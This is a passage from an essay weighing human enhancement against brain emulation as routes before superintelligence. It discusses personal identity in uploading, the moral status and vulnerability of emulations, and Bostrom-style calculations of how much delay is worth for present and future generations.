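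In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar accepts improvements that stay close to what humans can already do and rejects those that go far beyond it. By that standard, raising many people to the level of today's best scientists might be acceptable, but Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above average would not. One of Agar's reasons is that radical enhancement might create "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ours. This assumes that status can rise with ability, which is doubtful, since we don't give a physicist stronger rights than a plumber. Agar's other reason, given in *Humanity's End*, doesn't depend on that assumption and is the fear that if only some people were radically enhanced, they might tyrannise the rest.

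Fairness is a good argument for subsidies and a slow start, but a weaker one for a ban, which could create a black market for people with money. Bostrom and Sandberg also cite the bioethicist Leon Kass, who opposes enhancement but observes that unequal access matters only if enhancement is good for people.

### Would the copy be the same person?

A healthy person who agreed to a destructive scan would be risking their life without knowing whether the copy would be conscious or whether it would be the same person. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) raises both questions in *Mind Uploading*. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, based on an interview with Sandberg, compares such a scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

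Chalmers argues that a good enough copy of a brain would be conscious. He imagines replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do exactly the same job, so her behaviour never changes. If she ended up with no consciousness, then either it vanished when a single neuron was replaced or it faded while she kept insisting that she felt fine. Chalmers finds both implausible. Some philosophers reject his conclusion because they think consciousness depends on living tissue. The argument also assumes perfect replacements, which the first emulations would not be.

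A conscious copy might still be a different person from the original. Suppose a scanner copied the accountant without harming her, and she went home to her family. Most people would say that the woman at home was the accountant and the program was a copy. It is hard to see why the program would become her if the scanner had killed her instead.

But suppose surgeons replaced 1% of her brain with electronics each month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill her, so the woman at the end still seems to be the accountant. Surgeons might instead do all of this in an hour, or a second, and it is hard to say at what speed it would become fatal. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before having one. He is more confident that they would survive gradual replacement, but nobody knows how to do that. In a 2009 survey of 931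 other philosophers, 38% leaned towards saying that someone would survive a teleporter that destroyed her body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31% towards saying that she would die.

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that doubt about whether a person would survive uploading is reason enough to refuse it. The philosopher John Searle holds that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. If he is right, uploading is death, so someone who is 80% sure he is wrong still faces a 20% chance of dying. A reply, *Searle's wager* (2011), objects that a rule against doing anything that might kill us would forbid far too much. This objection is good if the risk is tiny but much weaker if it is 20%.

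It makes more sense to ask what the person would give up. If p is the chance that she survives as the emulation, the scan is worth the risk to her when

p × value of life as an emulation > value of her remaining biological life.

If p is 0.8, life as an emulation has to be only 25% more valuable, which could easily be true if it lasted for centuries. Agar expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine may have given people very long, healthy lives, so they would have more to lose by uploading. But he accepts that someone dying of cancer might reasonably choose differently.

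The order affects who would volunteer. If longer, healthier lives came first, few people would want a destructive scan. If emulation came first, most volunteers would probably be dying, and some might feel pressure from relatives or from a project that needed more brains to scan. A project could avoid most of this pressure by scanning only people who had agreed in advance and had already died.

### What would we owe to emulations?

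Even if the copy is a different person, it may have rights. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that two beings can deserve different treatment only if they differ in some relevant way. A faithful emulation would think as the accountant did and differ mainly in material and origin. The argument won't persuade philosophers who think consciousness requires living neurons, because they would consider the difference in material relevant.

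The problem would begin with animals, because researchers would emulate mice long before people. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers would assume that an emulated mouse may feel what a real one feels. They would then give it virtual painkillers or leave pain out of the model. This would limit the science, since researchers could not use a mouse without pain to study how mice learn to avoid it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go further and ban research that aims at artificial consciousness.

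Early human scans might produce people with brain damage. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's warning that, if nobody may switch them off, projects could end up with many emulated "patients" who need "significant resources" and have no realistic chance of a cure. At the 2026 memo's prices, running ten would cost about $3.5 billion a year. Pausing them would cost far less and would stop any suffering until somebody could repair the damage, but Sandberg thinks it is unclear whether researchers may store one patient and try again with another. Regulators could require a project to set aside money for storage and repair before its first scan.

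Backups make some harms to an emulation less permanent. If the accountant's copy crashed, her operators could restore last night's version, and she would lose a day. Restoring her after a painful experiment would remove the memory of the pain, but she would still have suffered.

The law would also have to decide what a copy may own. If the biological original and the copy both survive, Chalmers thinks it is natural for the original to keep the house and the friends. But if the accountant lives on in both, the copy has a much stronger claim to half the house. Courts could avoid many disputes by requiring people to divide their property and debts before copying, as they would in a will.

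Sandberg also asks whether people could gain extra votes by copying themselves. At first this would be very expensive, because each copy would need thousands of chips. So legislators would need property rules by the time the first copy was made, but would have longer to settle voting rules.

### Who would control whom?

An emulation would depend on whoever owned its hardware. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) calls one person vulnerable to another if she needs something for a good life and can get it only from him, and he may withhold it as he likes. A copy of the accountant would need chips just to exist, and anyone with access to them could erase her or change her personality. The thousandth copy might remember agreeing to the scan, but she could reasonably say she had not agreed to this owner or this job.

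To examine the ethics of creating emulations, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. The man who accepts will hold a remote control that can alter the child's mind or kill her. Accepting seems fine in a world where everyone always acts justly, but terrible in a world of sadists. Chomanski concludes that whether it is right to create emulations depends mainly on the institutions that restrain their owners, and prefers many competing institutions to a single central authority.

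Each part of the definition suggests a safeguard. Laws could forbid owners from deleting or editing a copy without her consent, and let her move to another data centre. But the right to move would help her little unless several companies had 20,000 chips to spare. Competition also has a drawback. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks a world of many competing powers would probably be more dangerous, so the arrangement that best protects emulations might be worse for everyone else.

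Emulations could also become the powerful party if thousands of loyal copies of one politician or executive held important jobs. Enhancement would concentrate power more slowly, because a gifted child can't be copied and will grow up with one vote and the right to quit her job. This is a strong reason to prefer enhancement first, even for someone who expects emulations to be just as wise.

### People alive now and future generations

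How long anyone should wait for a safer order depends partly on whose lives count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could cut their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it lengthens their lives on average when

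(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

We can use the same assumptions to calculate how much safer a delay would have to make superintelligence to be worthwhile for people alive now. The waiting times in the table are rough estimates, and the first depends on existing AI being able to do much of the research.

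| Wait | What the wait would allow | Chance of success needed, if it is now 50% | If it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Emulation | 51% | 82% |
| 25 years | Selected embryos grow up to be researchers | 91% | Even certainty isn't enough |
| 40 years | The same, with iterated selection | Even certainty isn't enough | Even certainty isn't enough |

In the table, everyone has the same one-in-40 risk of death each year, so nearly half of present people die during a 25-year wait. At the actual rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.5 billion would die, or roughly a fifth. The wait would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success from 50% to about 60%, or from 80% to about 97%. Someone who counts only present people therefore has reason to wait for selected children only if those children would make AI much safer, but might accept a short pause for emulation for a small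 gain in safety. Without help from AI, emulation looks much worse on this view. If it arrived in 2064, Sandberg's median date, someone now aged 40 would be 78.

Counting future generations makes a long wait much easier to justify. If 800 billion people could still be born, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 8 billion lives on average, compared with about 1.5 billion deaths during a 25-year wait. But a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from some other cause would add about 2.5 points of risk over those 25 years, so the delay would have to lower the risk from AI by more than that. This is still far less than the 10 points or more needed if only present people count. Enhancement first therefore appeals mainly to people who give great weight to future generations and think abler researchers would make a real difference.

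In *Full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom finds the paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic, because much of Bostrom's earlier work concerned the far future. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. He adds that even people alive now disagree about timing, because the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. If ordinary medicine greatly slowed ageing, most people could wait much longer, and the view focused on people alive today would differ less from one that counts future generations.

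Selected children and emulations don't exist yet, so someone who cares only about present people would ignore how those future lives might go. Hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse for creating thousands of miserable copies. Someone who cares about future people has to include emulations, and so has a reason to delay emulation until the law protects them, even if hurrying would make everyone else safer.
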